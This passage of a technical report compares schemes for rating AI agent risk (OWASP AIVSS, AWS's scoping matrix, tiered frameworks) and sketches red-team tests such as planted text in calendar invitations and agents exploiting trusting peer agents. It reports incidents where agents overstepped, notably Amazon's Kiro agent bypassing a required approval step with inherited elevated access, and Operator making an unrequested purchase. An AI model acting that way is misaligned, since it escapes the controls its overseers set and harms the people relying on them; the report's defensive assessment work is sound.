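Permissions still limit the worst harm an agent can do, but the permissions that matter are those of everything within its effective reach. An assessor who looked only at the support agent's tools would conclude that it can pay out $200 at a time. Through the bookkeeping agent, which accepts its requests, it might also change where the retailer pays its suppliers. The retailer could close that path by making the bookkeeping agent ignore requests from the support address. The retailer should still give the refund tool its own login, because as long as the tool uses the shared account, only the tool's code limits what the support agent can do with that account.

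A limit worked out this way can be too high, because some paths on the map may never work in practice. It can also be too low if the map is missing a token or a trusting agent, which is more dangerous because the company will believe it is safe. An assessor should cross out a path only when ordinary code or the receiving system blocks it. Expecting a model to choose the narrower tool is not enough, since in these experiments a single temporary error often changed its choice.

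## Scoring how much agency worsens a flaw

Security teams usually decide which flaws to fix first using a severity score that doesn't account for how freely a program acts. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises that score for flaws in agents. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It appears to be the latest version, and Spektion, a security vendor, was still using its formula in July.

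### The standard score for software flaws

AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security teams, released version 4.0 in November 2023, according to Red Hat's *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release* (2023). An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, and a standard function turns the answers into the score. Some questions are about the attack, such as whether it works over the internet and whether the attacker needs an account. Others are about the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data stay correct) and availability (whether the system keeps running). A score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low.

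Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* scores damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to "subsequent systems", which it defines as other things that suffer the impact, including human safety. The subsequent-system scores suit agents well. OWASP tells assessors to count every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools, the tasks it delegates and its messages to other agents. These systems together approximate the agent's effective reach.

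The two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a contributor to the wiki program XWiki asks whether damage to the host server is "subsequent" when some users already have permission to do anything on that server. The same question applies to the support agent, because its permissions already extend to the payment system.

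FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says the base score measures severity and warns against using it alone to assess risk. Severity here includes how easy the attack is as well as how much harm it does. People also disagree about the scoring. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), which studied the previous version, 85% of evaluators called CVSS inconsistent, although 80% still found it useful. According to *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), the programmers behind curl, a widely used download tool, have stopped using CVSS and instead discuss each flaw and choose one of four severity levels.

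CVSS can also underrate flaws that consist of plain-language instructions. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scored agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Some scored low under CVSS but high on the benchmark's own scale for agents. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adds that CVSS does not capture how easily an attacker can hijack a skill's instructions, or how two skills become more dangerous together. Both papers support adjusting the score, but a disagreement between two scales does not show which is right or how large the adjustment should be.

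### The ten factors

OWASP measures agency in a broad sense, using ten factors that each score 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column shows the support agent's scores, assuming the refund tool has its own login.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone on live systems | 1 |
| Tools | Its tools only read, or it has none | Its tools are broad and powerful | 0.5 |
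| Language | It takes only structured input | Plain language drives its tool calls | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same action | Its actions vary widely, with weak guards | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Logs explain every action | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions | 0.5 |
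| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on other roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It takes part in complex coordination | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can alter its tools or run code it writes | 0 |

The support agent's factor sum is 5.0. Another assessor could easily reach 4.5 or 6, because phrases such as "strict guardrails" leave room for judgement. The sum can also differ between flaws in the same agent. In one of OWASP's examples, an assistant scores 0 for tools because tools play no part in that attack.

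### The formula

The final score is

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum/10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor.

The formula adds an uplift to the CVSS score. The uplift is a share of the gap between that score and 10, set by the factor sum. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, on the grounds that many attacks on agents are plain text and AI can quickly turn a description into an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.0 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

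Take a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 in an agent with a factor sum of 9, using the default multiplier and no mitigation. The gap is 7.9, and 7.9 × 0.9 × 0.97 is about 6.9, so the score is 9.0. The same flaw in a much more limited agent barely moves, and neither does a flaw that was already severe:

| CVSS | Factor sum of 1 | Factor sum of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.9 |

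The scores of 2.1 and 9.4 come from OWASP's examples. In the first, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. OWASP gives that case a factor sum of 6.5, which raises the score from 2.1 to 7.1. In the second, an attacker uses an agent with access to internal development tools to infect other systems.

### When to constrain the agent

When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP concludes that the agent's setting is the main source of risk. It recommends reducing the agent's autonomy, restricting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. It says that patching the underlying flaw alone will not materially reduce the score.

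The advice is sensible for prompt injection, which nobody can fully patch, but the formula adds little evidence for it because the room for uplift shrinks as the CVSS score rises. A flaw scored 9.4 can gain at most 0.6, however freely the agent acts. In the second example, cutting the agent's connection to the development tools could prevent much of the damage. It would also lower the CVSS score, since that connection is why the assessor expected harm to subsequent systems. An owner who compared the two parts of the score might still conclude that constraining the agent was pointless.

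This also means tool access counts twice, once in the CVSS score and again in the tools factor. This objection and the calculations below come from applying the formula and the rubric, not from published criticism.

The formula can be rearranged as a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. If w is the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by 0.97, then without mitigation

AIVSS = (1 − w) × CVSS + w × 10.

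With a factor sum of 9, w is 0.873, so the flaw's CVSS score gets only about 13% of the weight. Any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is therefore rated Critical. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0, meaning no impact, would get 8.7. OWASP describes agency as a "force multiplier", but a multiplier should leave a score of 0 at 0.

The ten worked examples show the same compression. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are Critical. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. High scores are expected because the examples describe serious attacks, but a team with a hundred findings needs scores that distinguish between them.

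### Ten equal weights

Suppose an assessor scores the support agent's tendency to pay refunds on false claims. The attacker needs only an ordinary customer account, the attack is easy, and the direct result is a small loss of integrity. If the assessor records no harm to subsequent systems, the CVSS score is 5.3. With a factor sum of 5.0 and no mitigation, the AIVSS score is 7.6, or High.

Several changes to the agent would have the following effects, if the CVSS score stayed at 5.3:

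| Change | What changes in the formula | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7.6 |
| The refund tool uses the shared finance account | Tools rises to 1 | 7.8 |
| The retailer completes the agent's logs | Opacity falls to 0 | 7.4 |
| An employee approves every refund and reply | Autonomy falls to 0 | 7.1 |
| The payment system enforces the $2,000 daily cap | Perhaps the mitigation factor | 7.6, 6.3 or 5.1 |

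Letting the agent's tool access supplier payments raises the score as much as completing the logs lowers it. Logs help the retailer find and investigate a theft, but they do not limit how much a thief can take. The changes offset each other because all ten factors have equal weight, although OWASP says elsewhere that different factors matter most for different risks.

The score reflects the daily cap less well. In the earlier example, the cap reduced one night's loss from $120,000 to $2,000, but it changes none of the ten factors. The tools factor was already at 0.5, which covers any mixture of reading and writing within tight limits. The cap therefore affects the score only if the assessor counts it as a mitigation, and the size of the effect depends on whether they call it partial or strong.

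In a June 2026 comparison, AITBM, a rival scoring scheme, also describes the ten factors as equally weighted. It credits version 0.8 with improvements but says that all twelve "structural gaps" it had identified remain open. The missing features it lists include a profile with several separate ratings and a measure of the assessor's confidence. The comparison comes from a competitor with an interest in finding gaps that its own scheme fills, but both omissions are real. Reporting the ten factors separately would at least keep good logs from masking the risk of dangerous tools.

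By contrast, the security vendor Adversa AI uses a scheme in which blast radius (how much damage a compromised agent could do) multiplies the rest of the score and caps it. This is closer to the argument that permissions limit the worst harm, because an agent that can do very little damage cannot score highly just because its logs are poor.

### Strong mitigation and provisional constants

OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor can lower the final score below it. With strong mitigation, the 9.4 flaw in an agent with a factor sum of 9 drops from 9.9 to 6.6, which is Medium. No score can exceed 10 before mitigation, so strong mitigation limits every flaw's score to 6.7. A company that persuades its assessor that its mitigations are strong will therefore never have a High finding, even if a successful attack could shut down a city's water supply.

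The scoring rules partly protect against this. They assume no effective mitigation by default, and a strong rating requires validated controls that work consistently under real conditions. Mitigations that nobody has tested against realistic misuse count as partial at most, so a red-team test could decide whether a finding keeps 83% or 67% of its score. An assessor could still credit some controls twice. Human approval, for example, lowers the autonomy factor and could also count as a mitigation.

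OWASP says that 0.67 is a provisional value, chosen by consensus among the framework's designers, and that it will adjust the value as companies report how well mitigations work. The structure of the formula has also changed recently. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used that version to assess a protocol that lets agents make payments, and scored one threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 5.0 at 6.7, or Medium. The version 0.8 formula would score the same threat at 9.4, or Critical, assuming the factor sum stays at 5.0 even though one of the ten factors is different. Anyone comparing two AIVSS scores needs to know which version produced each.

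Small judgements can also change the band. The assistant with the shifting goal scores 7.1, just inside High, partly because it receives a full point for self-modification. The rubric reserves that point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and the example mentions none of these abilities. With half a point, the assistant would score 6.7 and the finding would drop to Medium.

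### Ranking without arithmetic

CVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. A flaw scoring 8 is worse than one scoring 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. For this reason, the security company Sophos warns against multiplying a CVSS score by an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw. OWASP tells assessors not to average AIVSS scores and to treat scores within a band as equivalent. But OWASP's AIVSS formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the difference, which makes sense only if the distances between CVSS scores reflect differences in severity.

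A tool called *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* avoids the problem by sorting flaws first by whether an assessor has confirmed that the relevant agentic risk is present, then by CVSS severity.

*AIVSS*, an unfinished draft from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, uses a decision table instead of a formula. The table's inputs are whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how powerful and autonomous the agent is, and how much damage there would be to the systems and data the agent can affect. Its output is one of four decisions: defer, fix on schedule, fix ahead of schedule or fix immediately.

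| Exploitation | Agent | Possible damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Closely supervised assistant | Critical | Ahead of schedule |
| None known | Broadly autonomous | Contained | On schedule |
| Public exploit | Autonomous within one field | Significant | Ahead of schedule |
| Active attacks | Autonomous within one field | Significant | Immediately |

The first two rows put possible damage ahead of autonomy, which seems right for an agent with dangerous permissions. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends rating the agent's power and autonomy once for the whole system, and again after major changes, instead of for every flaw. Each row of such a table is easier to check and dispute than a constant like 0.67. The draft's categories still require judgement, and its introduction is blank.

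### A score based on impact, autonomy and tools

Narayanan and Nagaraj, whose map of a bank's agents appeared earlier, also propose a score. It rates a whole agent instead of a single flaw:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the worst financial or operational harm, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of the agent's tool weights, which are 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading outside data, 2.5 for a reversible change and 5 for an irreversible one. T cannot exceed 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Agents scoring at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those scoring at least 15.2 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

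The weights address one of the faults in OWASP's formula, because the power to send money counts ten times as much as the power to read an internal record. The cap keeps a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One agent in the paper indexes documents with 60 read-only tools and scores 9.2, well within Tier 3. Simply adding its tool weights to I × A would have given it 32, near the top.

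The number of tools alone can raise an agent's tier, although the paper claims to prove that it never can. The paper argues that tools add at most 8.0 to the score, while Tier 2 requires 15.2. But this guarantees that an agent stays in Tier 3 only if it scores below 7.2 without its tools. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 scores 12.6 without tools, which puts it in Tier 3. Fourteen tools that read internal data would add 2.8 and move it into Tier 2. This example and the scores that follow are calculations from the paper's formula.

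If the support agent has an impact of 6, it scores 22.4 when it works alone and 8.0 when a person approves every action. Approval moves it from Tier 2 to Tier 3. In AIVSS, the same change lowered the refund flaw's score only from 7.6 to 7.1. Approval therefore lowers the score much more in Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, and probably too much. It divides the impact term by five, but most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

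The tiers also determine how much testing each agent gets. An agent with an impact of 9 and four tools that make irreversible changes would score 13.4 if a person approved every action. That puts it in Tier 3, where Narayanan and Nagaraj require only checks on the distribution of its outputs. They require prompt-injection tests for Tier 1. A bank that met only these minimum requirements might never test whether an attacker's text can make the agent propose a harmful transfer, which a tired employee could then approve.

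Nobody appears to have compared either score with losses from real incidents. Narayanan and Nagaraj calculated theirs for 17 invented agents, using their own impact and autonomy ratings. The simulation confirms that the formula sorts the agents as they intended, but it cannot test whether agents in Tier 1 cause more harm. OWASP's ten examples are also invented. It plans to calibrate the mitigation factor using results reported by companies, but it does not have those results yet.

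## Schemes that sort agents into levels

A severity score can rank agents, but a company still has to decide which controls each agent needs. Several schemes help by sorting agents into levels and listing controls for each. One of the most detailed is the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix, which AWS published on 21 November 2025. It has four levels, which AWS calls "scopes", a term unrelated here to the scope of a red-team test.

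### Amazon's four classes

AWS explains the classes with an agent that arranges meetings.

| Class | What the calendar agent does | AWS's rating of both agency and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no agency | A person asks for free times. The agent searches the calendars and reports back, and the person books the meeting. | None |
| 2: prescribed agency | The agent recommends a time and sends the invitation once the person approves. | Limited |
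| 3: supervised agency | A person asks for a meeting, and the agent books the best time without further approval. | High |
| 4: full agency | The agent notices that people want a meeting and books it, although nobody asked it to. | Full |

In the class 4 version, another AI agent has summarised a web conference. The calendar agent reads in the summary that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday, finds a time when all six are free and books it.

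Each higher class removes one restriction. Class 2 agents can change things, class 3 agents can make changes without approval, and class 4 agents can start work by themselves. A class 3 agent may ask for guidance, but it can continue if nobody answers.

### The controls for each class

AWS sorts its recommended controls into six "security dimensions":

- identity context, which covers who is making a request and what they may do
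- protection of data, memory and state, including against attackers who plant false information in an agent's memory
- audit and logging
- controls on the agent and its model, such as input checks and sandboxes
- agency perimeters, meaning limits on the agent's actions and resources
- orchestration, which covers how the agent works with tools and other systems

The controls in each dimension change from class to class. Identity and agency perimeters matter most for an agent's permissions.

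| Class | Identity | Agency perimeters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the user and the services, and allow read-only access to the few systems needed | Fixed limits and static quotas |
| 2 | Also verify the identity of whoever approves an action | A person approves any change to the limits, and extra access expires |
| 3 | Authenticate the agent itself, and delegate identity to it for actions it takes alone | Software evaluates and adjusts the limits while the agent runs |
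| 4 | Keep verifying identities throughout, and make the agent prove its own | The limits adjust themselves to the context, across several systems |

The identity controls clearly tighten, and AWS wants them to prevent the confused deputy problem. That is hard with the class 4 calendar agent. AWS has it book under the identity of the user asking for the meeting, but no user has asked it directly. The agent has to infer whose authority to use from another agent's summary, which a guest's remarks could influence.

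AWS's perimeters become more elaborate at higher classes, but not always tighter. AWS lists static quotas only under class 1, and a limit that software can raise is weaker than a fixed one. AWS does add that a class 4 agent must never operate outside its designed purpose. For anything that pays out money, the fixed external controls of AWS's "security box" are a better choice than limits that software can raise. The support agent's $2,000 daily cap on refunds is a static quota, and the retailer should keep it whatever the agent's class.

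### From approving to auditing

In the higher classes, people approve fewer actions and audit more, and AWS expects them to build more complex controls. AWS also recommends that a system automatically lower an agent's autonomy when the agent behaves strangely, for example by requiring approvals again.

Research on older kinds of automation suggests a difficulty with this plan. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as the degree of automation rose, people's workload fell and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when they had to take over after a failure. The retailer should expect something similar, although these studies did not involve language-model agents. An employee who has spent six months only auditing refunds may be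 slow to spot a bad one when the system suddenly starts sending them for approval.

### Agents that don't fit

Agency and autonomy rise together across AWS's four classes, so an agent that is high in one and low in the other fits none of them.

In the calendar example, the agent puts a meeting in people's calendars in every class from 2 upwards. Only the approval and the trigger change, and both belong to autonomy, yet AWS rates the agent's agency as limited, then high, then full.

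Suppose a database administrator's agent can alter any system in a company but needs approval for every step. The approval requirement puts it in class 2, but its access matches AWS's description of class 4. The legislation monitor described earlier starts its own work, as in class 4, but cannot alter any official record, which is closer to class 1. If the company assigns each agent to the lower of its two possible classes, it will probably protect the database agent's permissions too lightly and fail to watch the legislation monitor closely enough.

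### Huang's grid

Huang (2025) makes much the same objection in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Huang, who also chairs the AIVSS project, adds that "no agency" is a misleading name for class 1, because a read-only agent still decides which data to query and how to combine them, so it can expose private information.

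He proposes a grid with one axis for data operations and another for autonomy, which he confusingly calls "agency". Each cell's risk score is its row number multiplied by its column number.

| | Low autonomy (1) | Medium autonomy (2) | High autonomy (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write only (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The grid has a cell for each of the two agents that were hard to place. It also lets a company trade permissions against autonomy. In Huang's sample schedule, an agent starts with read-only access and high autonomy. When it gains write access, its autonomy drops to medium for six months.

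Huang's scores are less convincing. One of his examples is a fraud-detection agent that scans millions of transactions a day and can only flag suspicious ones. It scores 3. An agent that can write but needs approval for every change scores 2, which Huang considers acceptable with standard controls. Yet he describes the fraud detector as "inherently lower risk", because a person might approve a malicious change by the other agent. The scores therefore rank the two agents in the opposite order from his explanation. A company could still use the grid without the multiplied scores.

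His suggested limits also need adapting. He would raise an alert when the fraud detector reads more than 50,000 customer records in one session. A retailer with 10,000 customers could lose its entire database without triggering that alert.

### Allowed autonomy at ExxonMobil

Neither scheme rates what the model itself can do. Zheng and colleagues, whose two ExxonMobil systems appeared earlier, rate it on a scale from C1 to C5. They keep this apart from the Allowed Autonomy Level, which records what the company permits:

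| Level | What people do | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Carry out the task | Handles small pieces when called |
| A2, "instructions on" | Decide and act | Gives advice |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervise | Carries out a workflow |
| A4, "mind on" | Set goals and constraints | Acts without supervision of each step |
| A5, "mind off" | Set policies | Makes operational decisions itself |

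An assessor first rates the agent's capability, which sets the maximum level the company may consider. The company then picks a level whose risk it accepts. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. Using a stronger model raises the maximum level but doesn't by itself give the agent any new freedom. ExxonMobil could move its data-repair system between A2 and A3 without rating its capability again.

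The scheme leaves the crucial question of whether the risk is acceptable to the company's existing risk questionnaires, so it organises that decision but gives little help in making it. Level A3 is also broad, covering agents that need approval, agents whose actions someone can reverse, and agents that act without approval but have some other mitigation. AWS would put the first of these in class 2 and could put the others in class 3.

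### TrustX ARC

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses many more measurements. The framework, which is unrelated to the ARC proposal for robots, scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reversibility, data sensitivity and blast radius. Any score of 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest, as does the top level of autonomy, at which the user can only watch.

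The purpose is to stop harmless features from hiding a dangerous one in an average, as can happen in AIVSS. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the average score has no effect on whether an agent is rated low or medium risk, although they say they still use it for that. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on every dimension, so a single 2 puts the agent in Tier 2.

The resulting scheme is strict and separates few agents. Of the seven example types that Liu and colleagues score, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. The placement of agents that execute payments looks wrong. They score 1 for authority to act, although the rubric reserves 3 for full authority to execute transactions, and they are in Tier 2, below decision-support systems that only give advice but may read regulated data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scores can vary with the assessor's interpretation.

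The scheme's examples of Tier 3 include customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently, so the support agent belongs there. It would stay there even if an employee approved every refund and reply, because a public-facing agent can score 3 for blast radius alone. Tier 3 controls include third-party validation and regulatory reporting, and may include board approval. These are heavy controls for an agent that refunds $200 at a time. The twelve separate scores would be more useful to the retailer than the tier.

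### One level for each kind of action

In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, proposes six levels of autonomy but asks whether one agent might warrant Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others. At Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 3 the agent acts alone within limits, such as expenses of up to $1,000.

A small survey supports rating an agent's autonomy separately for each kind of task. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about an AI model for mathematics and search, nine of the model's developers rated how independently AI worked on eleven kinds of task in their own research. AI reached level 4 of 5 in running experiments and deploying software, but only level 2 in designing the model's architecture. These ratings are the developers' opinions of a single project of their own, but any one level would have misdescribed much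 of the work.

Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix makes the split its basic rule. In a post for SANS, a security training company, he divides an agent's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, the same kinds used earlier to grade the support agent's permissions. Each gets one of five levels:

- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the agent recommends, and a person acts.
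- Supervised: the agent acts after a person approves.
- Conditional: the agent acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- Independent: the agent acts, and a person audits afterwards.

Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. It can read every mailbox on its own, but a person approves each deletion because a mistaken deletion may be permanent. If suspect messages go to a recoverable quarantine instead, the agent can handle routine removals alone.

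Every grant of autonomy in the matrix also expires on a set date, so someone has to review it even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. The company can withdraw a grant sooner, for instance if the phishing agent removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. It also reconsiders the grant after a significant change of model, because the original decision was based on how the agent performed with the old one.

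### Classifying the support agent

The support agent is hard to place in AWS's scheme. Incoming mail starts its work, rather than an employee, which suggests class 4, the class for agents triggered by events in their environment. If the customer counts as the person who starts the task, the agent belongs in class 3. Its four narrow tools, however, fit AWS's description of limited agency in class 2. Class 4 is the safer choice because the retailer can't control who writes in.

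Zeltser's scheme gives several answers instead of one:

| Kind of action | Level now | A better level |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Independent, for any customer's account | Conditional: only the account of the email's verified sender |
| Send | Independent, to any address | Conditional: only to the verified sender, with a person approving anything else |
| Spend | Conditional: up to $200 per refund | Conditional: with a $2,000 daily cap, and approval for refunds to a new card |
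| Write and delete | Manual | Manual |

AWS's class 4 would lead the retailer to build continuous monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agent. Both are worthwhile, but the class doesn't single out any of the agent's permissions. The table shows that sending email is the least restricted one, and a sent email can't be recalled. Restricting which addresses the agent can email would remove one of the worst things it can do, but the agent would still be in class 4.

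Rating each kind of action separately can miss the lethal trifecta, so the retailer should consider what the agent can read when choosing its level for sending. The retailer could use the AWS class to plan monitoring and the finer table to set permissions.

An agent's level also has to reflect the controls that the system enforces. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Two people were supposed to approve changes to the live system, which sounds like class 2. But the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the approval step, so in practice it acted like a class 3 agent.

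Level numbers can't be compared across schemes. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studies agents that send email, run shell commands and manage files, but rates them only L2 on a scale from L0 to L5. To reach L3, an agent must recognise when a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. These agents are rated lower because they lack that skill, which may make them more dangerous. A buyer who is told that a product is "level 2" needs to ask which scale the supplier is using.

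### Whether higher levels predict more harm

No published study appears to have tested whether agents in the higher levels of any of these schemes do more harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, cataloguing 487 public reports of incidents and security flaws. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself. The share of cases with real victims rises steeply with autonomy, but so does the share discovered through actual use. The last column here comes from adding up the registry's published counts.

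| Autonomy shown in the case | Cases | Real harm | Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 92% |
| Needs approval | 25 | 8% | 92% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 69% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 44% |

Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations rarely involve a victim, because researchers usually find the flaw before anyone exploits it. They make up nearly all the cases at the two lower levels, which would keep the harm figures there low even if autonomy made no difference. After Kumar and colleagues adjusted for this across the full catalogue, the shares were almost flat at 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. The adjustment is shaky because it relies on one or two real-world cases for agents that need approval, but it removes most of the reason to read the original pattern as an effect of autonomy.

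The registry is even less useful for studying agency, because Kumar and colleagues had to record tool access as unknown for all 487 entries. Nobody can therefore use it to check whether harm was worse when agents had wider permissions. It also doesn't include the number of agents in use. A finding that half of all incidents involved fully autonomous agents would be alarming if those agents made up 5% of deployments, but unremarkable if they made up half.

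Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents and found twelve kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both low and high autonomy. A low level therefore doesn't rule out any of them, but the consequences can differ, as they did in two cases where a system went beyond the request. An image tool lightened a student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she asked for a more professional headshot. OpenAI's Operator agent, which a journalist had asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card.

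Incident reports gave too little detail for fine distinctions, so Wang and colleagues used only two bands. Public records are therefore still far from being able to test a scheme with five or six levels. Two coders agreed almost perfectly on which band applied (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the high band includes cases where a person only approves what an agent proposes, so it would include many agents that AWS puts in class 2.

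According to *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), a proper test would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them at low automation. It would also need levels coded by experts, losses measured on a common scale, and the number of deployments the incidents came from. Wang and colleagues have enough incidents and reliable coding, but they lack data on losses and the number of deployments.

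The retailer can collect those missing figures for its own agent, because it knows how many emails the agent handled, how many refunds were wrong and what they cost. If it records these each time it changes the agent's level, it will have better evidence for renewing or withdrawing autonomy than any published scheme provides.

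## Deriving the boundaries of a red-team test

AWS wrote its matrix to prescribe controls, and it doesn't say which tests an agent needs. A tester can still infer some by assuming that the controls AWS stresses for a class are the ones whose failure would do most harm there. For the calendar agent described earlier, that inference gives these tests:

| Class | What the tester tries to break | A test on the calendar agent |
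|---|---|---|
| 1: reads and reports | The privacy of the data, and the limits of the workflow | Can text in an invitation make it reveal a colleague's private appointments, or change a calendar? |
| 2: acts after approval | The approval step, and what the approver sees | Can an invitation go out unapproved, or reach an outside guest whom the approval screen doesn't show? |
| 3: acts alone on request | The limits on a long unattended run, and the stop mechanism | If it keeps rebooking one meeting all night, does a quota halt it? How many bookings go out after someone presses stop? |
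| 4: starts its own work | Triggers, memory and other agents | Can a guest's remark in a web conference make it book a meeting nobody wanted, or change how it books next week? |

A class 1 test checks whether the agent can leak data and whether its access is really read-only. Class 2 depends on a person's judgement, which is limited by the information on the screen. In class 3, only the quotas and the stop switch can contain a fault. In class 4, an attacker can supply the event that starts the agent's work.

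Each class needs most of the tests from the classes below it, plus its own. A class 4 agent also reads private data, so it needs the leak tests from class 1. It may need the approval tests too, because AWS recommends bringing approvals back when an agent behaves strangely.

A class suggests themes for a test but no targets, which have to come from the agent's permissions.

### What the testing guides cover

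The most detailed published guide for agents is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). Its lead author is Huang, who also proposed the grid of data operations and autonomy. The guide has twelve categories of threat, which apply to the support agent unevenly:

| Category | Relevance to the support agent |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and control hijacking | High: a stranger's email might direct its tools |
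| Checker out of the loop | High if employees approve some refunds or receive alerts |
| Critical system interaction | Moderate: it uses a payment system but no physical equipment |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | High: planted text might change its task |
| Hallucination exploitation | Moderate: it might invent a refund policy |
| Impact chain and blast radius | High: the bookkeeping agent acts on its emails |
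| Knowledge base poisoning | Low, unless outsiders can edit pages it consults |
| Memory and context manipulation | High if it keeps notes between sessions |
| Multi-agent exploitation | High, again because of the bookkeeping agent |
| Resource and service exhaustion | Moderate: false claims could use up the day's refunds |
| Supply chain and dependencies | Depends on who wrote its tools |
| Untraceability | Moderate: the retailer must be able to match each refund to an email |

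Each category comes with practical steps. To test authorisation, for example, Huang and the other contributors suggest giving an agent a task that needs extra permissions, trying to use them for something unrelated, and checking that the permissions are revoked when the task ends. To test the human checker, they suggest suppressing alerts and delaying the person's response to see whether the system escalates. The retailer could leave a flagged refund unanswered for a day and see whether the agent pays it anyway.

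The contributors deliberately left out threat modelling and risk ranking, so a team with two weeks to test an agent gets twelve sets of tests and no rule for choosing among them. The relevance ratings in the table are based on the support agent's permissions and connections, so another agent's ratings would be different.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) advises teams to start with the applications that matter most to the business or handle sensitive data, and adds that internal applications might be less risky than public ones. By that rule, the retailer would probably test its bookkeeping agent last because no customer can write to it, even though an attacker can reach it through the support agent.

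OWASP also divides red-team testing into four layers: the model, the prompts and filters around it, the wider system of interfaces and storage, and how people or other agents interact with it in use. Permissions belong mostly to the wider system, so a team that tests only the model won't find out whether the payment system refuses a $900 refund.

The six national cyber agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, come closest to basing tests on permission and autonomy. They recommend evaluating a system at different levels of autonomy and again when its tools, model or access change, for example with and without web search. They also suggest varying whether other agents are present.

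Following this advice can show which control stops an attack. Suppose an attack makes the support agent email one customer's address to another person. The testers repeat it with the email tool able to write only to the verified sender, then with the tool unrestricted but an employee approving every reply. If the restriction stops the attack, the retailer has a dependable fix. If only the employee stops it, the retailer is relying on that person to read every reply carefully, even when tired.

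### From permissions to a scope

The following procedure turns a list of permissions into a signed scope, a step none of these guides explains. It uses their advice and the earlier argument about reach.

1. **List the tools and accounts.** For every tool, record which account it logs in with and what the receiving system accepts from that account today.
2. **Work out the effective reach.** Follow the arrows from the agent through its tools, accounts and any other agents that trust it.
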